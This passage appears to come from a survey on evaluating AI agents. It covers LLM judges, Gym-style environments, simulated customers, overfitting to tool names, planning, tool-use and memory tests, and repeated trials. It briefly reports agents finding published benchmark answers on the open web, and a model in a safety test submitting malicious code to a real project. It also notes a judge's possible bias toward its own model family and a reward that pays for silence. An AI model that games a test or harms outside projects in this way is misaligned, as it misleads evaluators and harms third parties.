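*ClawTrack* reports far better agreement. Three experts and the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 50 turns on the same four qualities. The judge's scores correlated at 0.91 with the experts' average and had a kappa of 0.85, close to the experts' agreement with one another (0.87).

The sample is small. The 50 turns come from 25 tasks, and the four scores for each turn aren't independent, so the 200 pairs of scores provide less evidence than 200 independent pairs would. The turns were also selected at random, whereas Advani deliberately collected failures that looked like successes.

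The rubric probably matters more. The judge and the experts used the same one, with about 39 descriptions of good and bad behaviour per task, and the experts practised on five turns first. Much of the work was therefore matching turns to descriptions. High agreement shows that the judge applies the rubric much as people do, but people could also agree closely while applying a bad rubric. Scoring a turn's efficiency is also a different task from deciding whether a run that claims success actually failed.

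How well a judge agrees with human experts can depend heavily on the question. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) used an agent judge to compare evaluations written by two AI systems. The judge picked the same overall winner as most of the experts in 39 of 40 cases, but it matched them only 75% of the time on individual qualities and 50% of the time on the quality of the plans. The overall winner was fairly easy to guess because the experts preferred one of the two systems in about 80% of comparisons.

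### Judges and their own model family

Judges may also favour models from their own family. KC cites earlier research that found this bias in text grading, but the evidence from agent runs is weaker. Ghafouri's judges flagged fewer faults in runs by agents from their own family, but this difference disappeared after accounting for the types of fault in those runs. In *AgentRewardBench*, the GPT-4o judge overestimated GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena by 8 percentage points, but Qwen2.5-VL's by 19.

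*ClawTrack* is more exposed to this problem. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the rubrics for most of its tasks, which people then reviewed, and it also grades the runs. It is one of the ranked models too, and has the highest average process score on tasks without images or video. When three models from other families or versions graded the same runs, the average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.81. That is reassuring about the scores in general, but a small bonus for one model would barely change the correlation. Comparing each judge's rankings would be a better test.

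### Calibrating a judge

The usual remedy for a biased judge is to have people label a sample of runs, measure the judge's errors, and correct for them. If the judge passes a share $q$ of all runs, the corrected success rate is

$$\text{corrected rate} = q \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Multiplying by precision removes the runs it passed by mistake, and dividing by recall adds back the successes it missed. The GPT-4o judge in *AgentRewardBench* had an overall precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. Applying the correction to its WebArena scores gives:

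| Agent | Judge | Corrected | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.1% | 53.8% | 55.1% |
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 42.0% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 52.6% | 44.2% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 27.6% | 23.2% | 22.4% |

The correction works well for three of the agents, but it leaves Qwen's score 11 points too high and Qwen ranked above GPT-4o. A judge's errors can differ between agents, so the labelled sample should include runs from every agent in the comparison. Precision also falls when successes are rarer, so an old correction may not suit a new set of tasks.

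The same problem affects judges that monitor live agents for rare faults. Ghafouri estimates that only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be correct if 1% of runs were faulty, and nearly two-thirds if 5% were.

Judges also work better alongside code. In Ghafouri's study, a rule-based checker caught 71% of the planted faults, a majority vote of the six judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. For the airline, code could check the order of the calls and compare the refund in the database with the amount in the agent's reply. The judge could then focus on whether the reply promises anything the tool results don't support, an error that Mohammadi's step-checking judge usually missed.

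## Gym-style interactive environments

An airline can't safely test a new agent on real bookings, so it uses a copy of its booking system. A gym-style environment adds a small, standard set of commands to such a copy, so the same test works for any agent that can use them.

### Reset and step

Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) designed the `reset` and `step` commands in *OpenAI Gym* for reinforcement learning, where researchers were comparing algorithms on separate collections of games and simulated robots. `reset` puts the environment in a starting state and returns the first observation. `step` carries out one action and returns a new observation, a numerical reward, a signal showing whether the episode has ended, and some extra information. An episode is one run from the reset to the end, so for a language agent it is the same as a trial.

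Gym standardised the environment and left the agent's design open. This suits language agents because their harnesses differ widely. Each Gym environment also has a version number, since scores from before and after a change to the environment cannot be compared.

An episode can end by termination or truncation. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes Gym's maintained successor, distinguishes the two more clearly than Gym did. An episode terminates when the agent reaches a certain state, such as having completed the refund, and is truncated when time runs out. Both can produce a failed trial, but an agent that runs out of time might have succeeded with a longer limit.

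### The underlying model

The mathematical model of such an environment is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the chosen action. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees only some of the state. Towers and colleagues write the process as

$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, R, \Omega, O, \mu)$$

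| Symbol | Meaning | In the airline test |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{S}$ | Possible states | The booking database and the conversation so far |
| $\mathcal{A}$ | Possible actions | Tool calls and messages |
| $T$ | How an action changes the state | The cancel call marks a booking as cancelled |
| $R$ | The reward | 1 if the run meets the success criteria |
| $\Omega$ | Possible observations | Tool results and customer messages |
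| $O$ | What the agent sees in each state | One booking, not the whole database |
| $\mu$ | How likely each starting state is | The databases prepared for the tasks |

`reset` draws a starting state from $\mu$ and returns an observation of it. If the state is $s$ and the agent takes action $a$, `step` produces a new state $s'$, an observation $o$ and a reward $r$:

$$s' \sim T(s,a), \qquad o \sim O(s'), \qquad r = R(s,a,s')$$

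A game may give points after every move, but environments for language agents often give a single reward at the end, which amounts to grading the outcome.

### An episode on the web

BrowserGym, which Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues (2024), in *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research*, describe, applies the same commands to a working web browser. One of their sample tasks asks which year Einstein was born. An episode could go like this, with a failed click borrowed from another of their examples:

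1. The evaluation harness calls `reset`. The task's setup code opens Google and returns the question. The agent receives the question, a list of open tabs, a screenshot, and a text description of the page that gives each button and box an identifier.
2. The agent types a query into the search box. BrowserGym translates this action into browser code, runs it and returns the updated page. The task's validation code finds no reply to the user yet, so the reward is 0 and the episode continues.
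3. The agent clicks the search button, but a menu of suggested searches is covering it. The click fails, and the next observation includes the error message.
4. The agent presses Enter instead, and the results load.
5. The agent sends the user a message containing "1879". The validation code finds the number, returns a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

A test on saved pages would have missed the recovery in steps 3 and 4. But the agent could have answered from memory in its first action and received the same reward, because this check doesn't require it to use the browser.

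### How developers build environments

Building an environment usually means preparing a container (an isolated package of software and settings), tools, starting data and a final check. BrowserGym is one of several projects that do this for language agents. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers software repairs, and *MLGym* (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) covers machine-learning research. *AgentGym* (Xi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) brings together 14 varied environments.

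| Environment | What the agent works on | Starting point | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserGym | Web pages | Setup code logs in, creates any records needed and opens a page | Code checks the page, the site's database or the agent's messages |
| SWE-Gym | Python projects | The code as it was when someone reported the issue | Unit tests |
| MLGym | 13 research tasks, from image classification to game strategy | A baseline for the agent to beat | The task's own performance measure |
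| AgentGym | Online shops, word games, simulated households and others | A task description and a prepared environment | A score from 0 to 1 |

Much of the difficulty in building SWE-Gym was getting old code to run. Pan and colleagues collected 64,689 issues from 358 projects, but running the code for each issue required the right versions of other software. They concentrated on 11 projects and configured these dependencies by hand, then kept only the issues where the developers' own fix made more tests pass. The whole process took about 200 hours of human work and produced 2,438 tasks.

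The 14 environments in AgentGym need different and sometimes conflicting software, so Xi and colleagues run each one as a separate web service and give agents the same interface to all of them.

MLGym's rewards are less clear-cut than a passed test, because an image classifier can nearly always improve a little. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which uses MLGym to test research agents, therefore reports both whether the agent beat the baseline and an overall score for its intermediate submissions.

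An agent might edit a user's profile on one of WebArena's copied websites, so BrowserGym restores the containers to their starting state before testing the next agent. Tasks within the same run can also interfere with one another and may have to follow a set order. Because of these dependencies, Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues could run only two to four WebArena tasks at once, although a laptop can handle up to 20 independent browser tasks.

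A customer-service environment also needs a simulated customer, who in the airline tasks can only talk. *τ²-bench* adds a telecom setting in which the customer also has tools, such as an airplane-mode switch on a mock phone. The agent has to diagnose the fault and talk the customer through the repair.

A program built the telecom tasks by combining small faults. Each fault comes with a function that creates it, the tool calls that fix it, and a check that the phone works again. The program produced 2,285 tasks and confirmed that each stays unsolved until every fix is in place. The benchmark uses 114 of them.

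### Harbor and Exgentic

Most of these projects have their own format, so connecting every agent to every benchmark takes a lot of programming. With 22 agents and 80 benchmarks, this could require 1,760 separate connections. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to about 102 by using one adapter for each benchmark and one connection for each agent.

Every task in Harbor has an instruction, an environment, tests and a solution. Harbor standardises how developers package and run a task, but each benchmark keeps its own definition of success. To check that an adapter hasn't changed a benchmark's difficulty, Shi and colleagues run the same agent and model with the same settings on the original and converted versions and compare the scores.

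Converting a task can still break it. GAIA2 tests agents on a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. In all four GAIA2 tasks that reached Shi and colleagues' human reviewers, the adapter never triggered the events that the grader was waiting for, so every trial timed out. Selecting tasks that agents fail also selects some that nobody can pass, and the reviewers, who were looking for difficult tasks, rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken.

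A shared framework makes it easier to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Shi and colleagues ran eight models, each in two harnesses, on 54 benchmarks. After they adjusted for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst models was about five times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. That ratio depends partly on which models and harnesses they chose, because the models ranged from small, cheap ones to the leading models of the time, and there were only four harnesses.

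The harness noticeably affected scores on Harbor-Index, a set of 82 difficult tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 23 with Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and 16 with Terminus-2, which works with any model but has no built-in tools for images or the web. Across all the models tested, about a third of the failures were timeouts, so the scores also depend on the time limit.

Exgentic has a similar aim, offering one interface for running any agent on any benchmark. The Open Agent Leaderboard uses it to rank complete systems, including their tools and methods of planning and recovering from errors, and reports cost alongside quality. Yehudai and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote the Exgentic paper, describe Harbor and Exgentic as first steps towards testing the same agent across many environments.

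### From simulation to real use

Suppose an agent handles 80% of an airline's simulated refund requests correctly. The airline can expect a similar rate with real customers only if the simulated booking system responds as the real one would, and the simulated customers act like real people and make the same kinds of requests. The agent also must not have relied on quirks of the test's interface.

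How closely the environment matches the real one depends on the kind of work. A container for a coding task can run the same software as a developer's computer, so the code should behave much the same in both. But the container doesn't reproduce review by the project's maintainers, who would have rejected many of the passing patches in METR's study. A simulated booking system usually simplifies more. For example, it may never time out, and staff may never change a booking halfway through the conversation.

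### Live websites and frozen copies

Web agents can be tested on copies of websites or on live sites. WebArena uses copies of shops and forums that stay the same until someone changes them, whereas AssistantBench sends agents onto the open web. Live sites are more realistic but make results hard to repeat. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues point out that a site can change its layout or content without notice, and may use a different language depending on the user's country. Changes like these caused the OSWorld grading errors that Zhu and colleagues found.

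If an airline tests one version of its agent in March and another in June, it should use a frozen copy of the website for both tests. On a live site, the effect of a redesign between the tests could be mistaken for a change in the agent's performance. Running both versions on the live site at the same time would reduce this problem, but neither result would be easy to reproduce later. Live sites are better for testing whether an agent can handle an unfamiliar page.

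Test conditions can change even when the websites are frozen. Companies sometimes update the models they offer online without renaming them, and new versions of the browser software can alter a test. AgentLab, the companion software to BrowserGym, records software versions and can replay an earlier run's actions to show where the agent's observations have changed.

Scores from live sites can also be unrealistic. WebVoyager tests agents on 15 popular live websites, but later research cited by Yehudai and colleagues suggests that its results are too optimistic and proposes a stricter test, Online-Mind2Web. On the open web, agents can find a benchmark's published answers, as some did on AssistantBench. Their mistakes can also affect real people, as when a model in a UK AI Security Institute test submitted malicious code to a real software project.

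### How well simulated customers behave

*τ²-bench* checks its simulated customers for errors. GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent, and two annotators reviewed each conversation for places where the customer departed from its instructions, misused a tool or said something unnatural or inconsistent. An error was critical if it made the task impossible.

| Setting | Conversations | Error rate | Critical error rate |
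|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

A critical error by the simulated customer makes the agent fail through no fault of its own. GPT-4.1 passed 56% of the airline tasks, so if these conversations were typical, such errors could account for 13 of every 44 failures. They matter less when comparing two agents that are equally affected, but they make the success rate a poor estimate of what real customers would experience.

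The simulated telecom customer makes fewer errors because the mock phone limits what it can do. Fewer errors don't necessarily mean it behaves more like a person, since the annotators compared the simulated customers with their instructions, not with real customers. A direct test of realism would give the same agent matched requests from real and simulated customers and compare its success rates.

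IntellAgent, which generates customer-service tests automatically, produces scores that correlate closely with those from τ-bench. This agreement doesn't show that either benchmark reflects performance with real customers, because both could simulate customers inaccurately in the same way.

Results from the telecom tasks suggest that the customer's behaviour has a large effect on the agent's success. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower when it had to guide the customer than when it controlled all the tools itself, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. Agents also tended to do better with a simulated office administrator who is comfortable with phones than with a simulated retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming. An airline that tested its agent on the wrong mix of simulated customers could therefore get a misleading result, even if the customers were convincing.

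### Training and testing in the same environment

An environment that can test an agent can also train one, since testing and training both need a task, something that responds to actions, and a score. Pan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in SWE-Gym, kept 491 successful trajectories, and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate them. The Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. *R2E-Gym* (2025), which combined a larger training environment with methods for choosing among several attempts, reported 51% on the same benchmark.

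These gains could come from better programming or from familiarity with this type of test. Pan and colleagues used different projects from those in SWE-bench, so the Qwen model couldn't have learned the answers from its training tasks. But both sets consist of Python issues extracted by the same script and graded by the same kind of unit tests.

Some of the improvement does look general. Before training, the Qwen model repeated the same action three times in a row on 29.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and training made this less common. However, Pan and colleagues found that models consistently did worse on SWE-Gym than on SWE-bench. They suggest that SWE-Gym includes more complicated projects, but also that models and harnesses may be overfitted to SWE-bench's particular tasks.

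Brockman and colleagues wrote in 2016 that without a hidden test set, someone has to check whether an algorithm has been overfitted to the problems used to test it. They asked Gym's users to publish explanations and code so that others could judge.

Training can also magnify a small fault in a grader. For example, the original τ-bench reward gives full marks for staying silent on some of the impossible requests. An airline agent trained with that reward might learn to stay silent more often, and testing it with the same reward would then show an improvement.

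### Agents that learn the interface

In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained agents understand their tools or have learned to repeat familiar commands. Trajectory-SFT trains a model to imitate recorded runs, usually by a stronger model. Gu and colleagues changed only the names of the actions in 16 environments from AgentBench and AgentGym, using synonyms in one version and meaningless symbols in the other. Both versions kept full descriptions of what each action did, so an agent that read the descriptions could still do the task.

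On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the difference was dramatic. The AgentLM models in this table had trained on trajectories from AgentBench, while the GPT models had not received this training from the researchers:

| Model | Original names | First renamed version | Second renamed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |
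| AgentLM-7b | 55.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-14b | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| AgentLM-70b | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

All three AgentLM models beat all three GPT models with the original names but could barely do the task with new ones. Gu and colleagues found that trained agents sometimes kept trying to use the old names, which no longer worked. An airline could see the same failure if it renamed its cancellation tool after training an agent.

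In most environments, the untrained models' scores changed little or moved in both directions when the actions were renamed, which is evidence that renaming doesn't simply make the task harder. But GPT-5-mini's score collapsed in one version, so a fall in score doesn't by itself prove that an agent was trained on the old names.

WebShop is also an extreme case. AgentLM-14b scored about 38 on database tasks under all three sets of names. The AgentLM models are based on Llama 2, from 2023, and newer models that Gu and colleagues trained generally kept more of their ability, though some of the apparent benefit of training still disappeared. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, training raised Qwen3-14B's score from 50.5 to 55 with the original action names. Under the two sets of new names, the trained model scored 44 and 36, while the untrained one scored 49 and 45. A developer who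 tested only with the original names would have chosen the model that scored lower with renamed actions.

Keeping some tasks out of training doesn't prevent this. AgentGym sets aside 1,160 of its 20,509 instructions for testing, but the test uses the same environments and action names as the training data. *ML-AutoResearch* separates training and test data further by training agents in automatically generated environments and testing them on MLGym. Renaming the actions is a simpler check that developers can add to an existing test. The airline could run its agent on the same bookings with the original tool names and with new ones, and treat a large drop in score as a reason not to trust the original result.

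## Separate tests of planning, tool use and memory

Renaming an agent's tools tests only whether the agent reads their descriptions. Developers use other narrow tests for planning, tool use and memory. If an airline agent fails to rebook a passenger, it may have taken the steps in a bad order, sent a badly formed tool call or forgotten the passenger's dates. An outcome check gives the same score in all three cases.

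A separate test is meant to isolate one ability by holding everything else fixed. Planning tests often state all the rules and starting facts, so the model has nothing to look up. A simple tool test supplies the tool descriptions and a request with a known correct call, and a memory test supplies earlier conversations and a question that depends on them. The separation is never complete, because a model that misreads the instructions will do badly on all three kinds of test.

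### Checking a plan against formal rules

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, adapted puzzles from research on automated planning. Each puzzle has a formal description, which a program turns into ordinary English for the model. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. If $s$ is the set of facts that are currently true, action $a$ is legal only if $\text{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and it then produces the state

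$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

A validator works through the plan one action at a time. The plan is valid if every action is legal and the goal holds at the end.

In one puzzle, a yellow block sits on an orange one and a red block sits on a blue one. The goal is to put the orange block on the red one. GPT-4 moved the yellow block to the table, then the red block, and then stacked the orange block on the red one. Moving the red block was unnecessary, so the plan took six actions instead of the stored answer's four. The validator still accepted it, because it checks plans against the rules, not against a stored answer. This avoids the main weakness of reference trajectories, but only for tasks whose rules someone can write out in full. In a separate part of PlanBench, the model must find an optimal plan.

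Valmeekam and colleagues also replaced the familiar names with misleading words or random strings, much as Gu and colleagues later renamed agents' tools. Changing the names in the puzzles helps show whether a model is planning or recalling similar puzzles.

Early language models did very badly at such puzzles, but that is no longer true of the best ones. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new and much harder tasks. PlanBench's block puzzles have at most five blocks, whereas theirs have up to 477. The models could not use tools, and a validator checked every plan:

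| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planning program | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Gemini's reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight puzzle types even with random names, so memory may have helped it solve those. On the other four, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total with random names, which is fairly good evidence that it can plan.

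PlanBench is now too easy to separate the strongest models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of the tasks taken from PlanBench. GPT-5.4 averaged 28%, but the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77%, so something other than planning ability probably lowered GPT-5.4's score. La Malfa and colleagues also used a language model instead of a validator to compare each plan with the stored answer.

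### Long plans with many constraints

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find the facts a plan depends on as well as put its steps in order. It has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. In the travel tasks, an agent has to search a database for trains, hotels and opening hours, then write a schedule accurate to the minute that stays within the budget.

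Code checks each itinerary in eight areas, such as timing, route and cost, and each area is worth an eighth of the "commonsense" score. The "personalised" score is 1 if the plan meets all the traveller's own requirements and 0 otherwise. The composite score averages the two. Suppose a plan meets every personal requirement but sends the traveller to a museum on the day it closes. It scores 7/8 for common sense and 1 for personalisation, which gives a composite score of 0.94, but it doesn't count as fully correct.

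GPT-5.2 had a composite score of 85.8%, but only 35% of its travel plans were fully correct. A gap this large can arise without a serious weakness in any one area. If each plan had to meet nine independent conditions and had a 90% chance of meeting each, only 39% of plans would meet them all.

The checks also depend on a language model that first converts the itinerary into a fixed format. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) examined 20 answers in which an agent had submitted several drafts at once. The default converter picked one draft every time, which hid the agent's failure to settle on a plan. According to Qwen (2026), a revision of DeepPlanning also corrected some wrong answers in the shopping tasks.

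Newer models still do poorly on multi-day plans. In *LiveGeo*, a benchmark for geographic agents from November 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with 8.7% of itineraries correct. Grok 4.5 got 6%, and none of the other six models exceeded 2%. Here too, one incompatible choice makes the whole itinerary wrong, so these low scores don't mean that the agents usually choose unsuitable places.

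### From single function calls to thousands of tools

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) first tested models on single requests. Suppose a user asks for a 200-dollar refund on booking AB12. The grader parses the model's call and checks the tool's name and each argument against the expected ones. The call fails if the booking reference is missing, but named arguments can appear in any order. For some tasks, the benchmark also runs the call, which can reveal errors that comparing structure would miss.

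These early tests were fairly artificial because they gave the model all the information it needed at once. Yehudai and colleagues describe later versions that added multi-turn conversations and data that persists between calls. If the first call changes a booking, for example, the next has to work with the changed booking.

Small changes to a request can also test whether a model refrains from calling a tool when it should. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) describes a multi-turn test that removes a function the request needs, leaves out a value that the agent should ask for, or adds long, distracting text. An agent that invents a missing booking reference instead of asking for it would fail, even if its call were correctly structured.

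Two current benchmarks, MCP Atlas and Tool Decathlon (also called Toolathlon), use tools from real servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to software. Yehudai and colleagues say both remain challenging despite large improvements in models.

With a very large toolset, an agent has to find the right tool before it can call it. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. The agent can't see the full list of tools, so it searches for ones that use the information it has or produce the information it needs. Every task requires at least five different calls.

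Liu and colleagues then blocked some useful tools, always leaving at least one way to finish. The tools that replaced them might return an error, do a similar but different job, or return nonsense, such as a refund status of "tuna". GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks with no tools blocked and 11.4% under the most severe blocking. Agents had particular trouble when a tool failed without an error message. These results measure planning and recovery as well as tool use, so a low score alone doesn't show which ability is weak.

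### Remembering events, facts and procedures

Yehudai and colleagues distinguish three kinds of memory, and an agent can be good at one and poor at another. Episodic memory covers past events, such as a customer's cancelled trip in March. Semantic memory covers facts, such as the customer's home airport. Procedural memory covers how to do things, such as rebooking a flight with a partner airline.

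Facts that change make a useful test of memory. Suppose a customer tells an agent in January that she flies from Manchester. In May she mentions that she has moved and now uses Heathrow. In June she asks the agent to book a flight to Rome from her usual airport, and it chooses Manchester.

Qi and colleagues write an agent's memory as separate functions, which helps to show what could have gone wrong:

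$$m_{t+1} = \psi(m_t, h_t), \qquad c_t = \phi(x_t, m_t), \qquad r_t = R(x_t, c_t)$$

Here $\psi$ adds the latest exchange $h_t$ to the memory $m_t$. When a new message $x_t$ arrives, $\phi$ retrieves the relevant part of the memory, $c_t$, and $R$ reasons about it. A failure in any of the three could lead to Manchester:

| Failure | What an evaluator would find |
|---|---|
| Storing | The saved notes mention only Manchester |
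| Retrieving | The notes mention Heathrow, but the search returned only the January note |
| Using | The agent read both notes and followed the older one |

The final answer is the same in all three cases, so the evaluator has to inspect the saved notes and the retrieved text. The evaluator can also put both notes directly in the agent's prompt. If the agent then chooses Heathrow, the fault was probably in storing or retrieving the notes.

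An agent can also give the right answer despite a fault. One that keeps only the newest note would choose Heathrow but couldn't say where the customer flew from before she moved.

LongMemEval tests an assistant with questions about long chat histories spread over many sessions. The assistant must find a fact, combine facts from several sessions, reason about dates, use updated information, or decline to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. MemoryAgentBench gives an agent material piece by piece and tests whether it can retrieve information, learn from new examples, understand long texts, and handle information that contradicts an earlier version. Yehudai and colleagues conclude from MemoryAgentBench and similar work that current methods still struggle to stay consistent over long histories and to handle information that changes.

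*MobilePA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that use phone apps and services, scores several stages of memory separately. Across 14 models, the average scores were 83.8% for retrieval, 74.0% for a stage called "gate", and 89.2% for completing the task under certain conditions. These rates cover different sets of attempts rather than successive stages of one process, so multiplying them does not give the share of attempts that succeed at everything. The product is 55%, while the measured share was 66.1%.

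The top overall scores on this benchmark are close. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) reports 77.1% for its own 27-billion-parameter system, 76.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 75.7% for Claude Opus 5.

### Whether good parts make a good agent

There is little evidence that a model will make a good agent if it plans well, calls tools correctly and remembers what it needs, and some evidence suggests otherwise.

The most direct test compares planning with acting on the same tasks. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) first asked models for a complete plan, then had them carry out the task through tools. The best result fell from 77.5% for planning to 40% for acting. The tools gave agents all the information in the written task, and they had enough time to read it, make the same plan and follow it, but most started acting without reading and planning first. Their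 instructions advised them to check the current state when unsure, but only 7.3% of their actions came after a fresh check.

This is good evidence that an ability can go unused. It is weaker evidence about current agents, because the newest models in the study were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. The rules were also harsh, since one illegal action ended the run and agents had no chance to recover.

Other researchers have looked for correlations between scores on separate tests and success on whole tasks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.60 between knowledge scores and success on τ²-bench's retail tasks across 20 models. *APTBench* (2025) found mostly weak, negative correlations between general benchmarks and agent benchmarks, including those same retail tasks. The two papers used different models and tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but neither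 supports choosing an agent by its general scores alone.

Carefully chosen questions may work better. *PACE* (2026) looks for cheap, non-agentic questions that can stand in for agent benchmarks, and according to *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026), a small set can predict models' overall agent scores. Such predictions could save a lot of testing, but they don't show that improving one ability would improve the agent, since stronger models tend to do better at many things at once.

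Changing one component while keeping the model fixed gives better evidence of that component's effect. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, gave agents handwritten plans for a selection of τ²-bench's retail tasks. The comparison group received the same number of words, taken from the retail policy and shuffled. The real plans raised the success rate by 7.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 1.2 to 13.4. Whoever wrote the plans may have known the correct answers, which would exaggerate the benefit.

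The same component also helped some models much more than others. Qwen and Kimi had similar success rates without a plan, about 10% and 12%. Compared with the shuffled text, the plan raised Qwen's rate by 13 percentage points and lowered Kimi's by about 1, though the estimates for single models are imprecise.

The benefits of individual components did not add up when the components were combined. Zhang, Xu and Chen also tested an agent with a full set that included the plan, memory, repair and a final check. On tasks that change records, its success rate was about 4 percentage points lower than the basic agent's in matched runs. The drop is uncertain because they had fewer runs with the full set, but they found no sign of a large combined gain.

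They also gave six models separate tests of planning, failure detection and tool coordination. Adding the test scores to a statistical model barely improved its predictions of which runs would succeed, raising the AUC by 0.01. Six models are too few to settle whether the scores help, and the tool coordination test's results were inconsistent with each other.

Better planning methods can greatly improve scores on tasks that depend heavily on planning. *HyperMCTS* (2026) kept the model fixed and replaced a simple loop of reasoning and acting with a search through possible plans, which raised Qwen3.6-27B's share of fully correct DeepPlanning trips from 10.4% to 33.8%. La Malfa and colleagues added a conventional planning program and agents that prepare its input, and GPT-5.4's scores on PlanBench rose to between 90% and 100%. The same addition didn't help GPT-5.4 with trip planning, and it made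 almost no difference to Gemini 3 Flash, which was already solving nearly everything.

A developer can't safely assume that a component's benefit will carry over to another model or task. *ComponentBench* (2026) tests how well agents operate individual parts of a web page, but leaves to future work whether its scores predict success on whole tasks.

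## Repeated trials and A/B comparisons

To test whether a component helps, an evaluator compares two scores. Chance affects both, partly because the same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The measured benefit of handwritten plans on τ²-bench, for example, had a wide margin of error.

### What one trial can miss

One pass on a refund task doesn't show whether the airline's agent would succeed every time or only half the time. In an extreme case from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run of an expense-claim task and 0.10 on its third, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 on all three runs. A developer who saw only the third runs would have thought the two models equally bad at the task.

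Averaging over many tasks cancels out some of this randomness. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measures how much remains, using twelve combinations of model, harness and settings on SWE-bench Verified. Each combination attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so an apparent improvement of two or three points could be due to chance alone.

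Half of these combinations used a temperature of zero, which should make the model always choose the most likely next word. Their scores varied about as much as the others' did. Small rounding differences in the hardware can still change a word, and that change affects everything that follows. In two runs of one task, a Qwen model wrote the same text for 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then phrased its next sentence differently. One run then searched a single file and ended in a broken patch, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

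Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point gain requires about nine runs of each version over the 500 tasks, and a 1-point gain requires 36. One run of each is enough for a 10-point gain.

A single trial per task can separate agents whose scores are far apart. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up programs, ran eight agents three times each. An agent's reward on the same task varied by 7 to 13 points on average, but the same agents came first, second and last in every round. Only agents with similar scores changed places.

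### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures summarise repeated trials. pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ trials succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If an agent has a probability $p$ of completing a task, and its trials are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

At 75% success, pass@3 is $1 - 0.25^3$, or 98%, while pass^3 is $0.75^3$, or 42%.

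Pass@3 may be the right measure for a coding agent, because a programmer can ask for three patches and keep one that passes the tests. This assumes that someone can recognise the good patch. An airline can't choose the best of three attempts at cancelling a booking, so it wants an agent that works for every customer. Pass^k, which the τ-bench paper introduced, comes closer to measuring that.

On a benchmark, the evaluator calculates each measure for every task and then takes the average. The result depends on how the successes are spread over the tasks, which the overall success rate doesn't show. These three agents all succeed 75% of the time:

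| Agent | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 75% of the time on every task | 98% | 42% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, and half the time on the rest | 94% | 56% |
| Always succeeds on three-quarters of the tasks, and never on the rest | 75% | 75% |

The last agent would be the easiest for an airline to use, because staff could handle the requests it always fails, whereas the first agent could fail on any request.

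In practice, the evaluator doesn't know $p$ and has to estimate both measures from a limited number of trials. If the agent succeeds in $c$ out of $m$ trials of a task, the usual estimates for that task are

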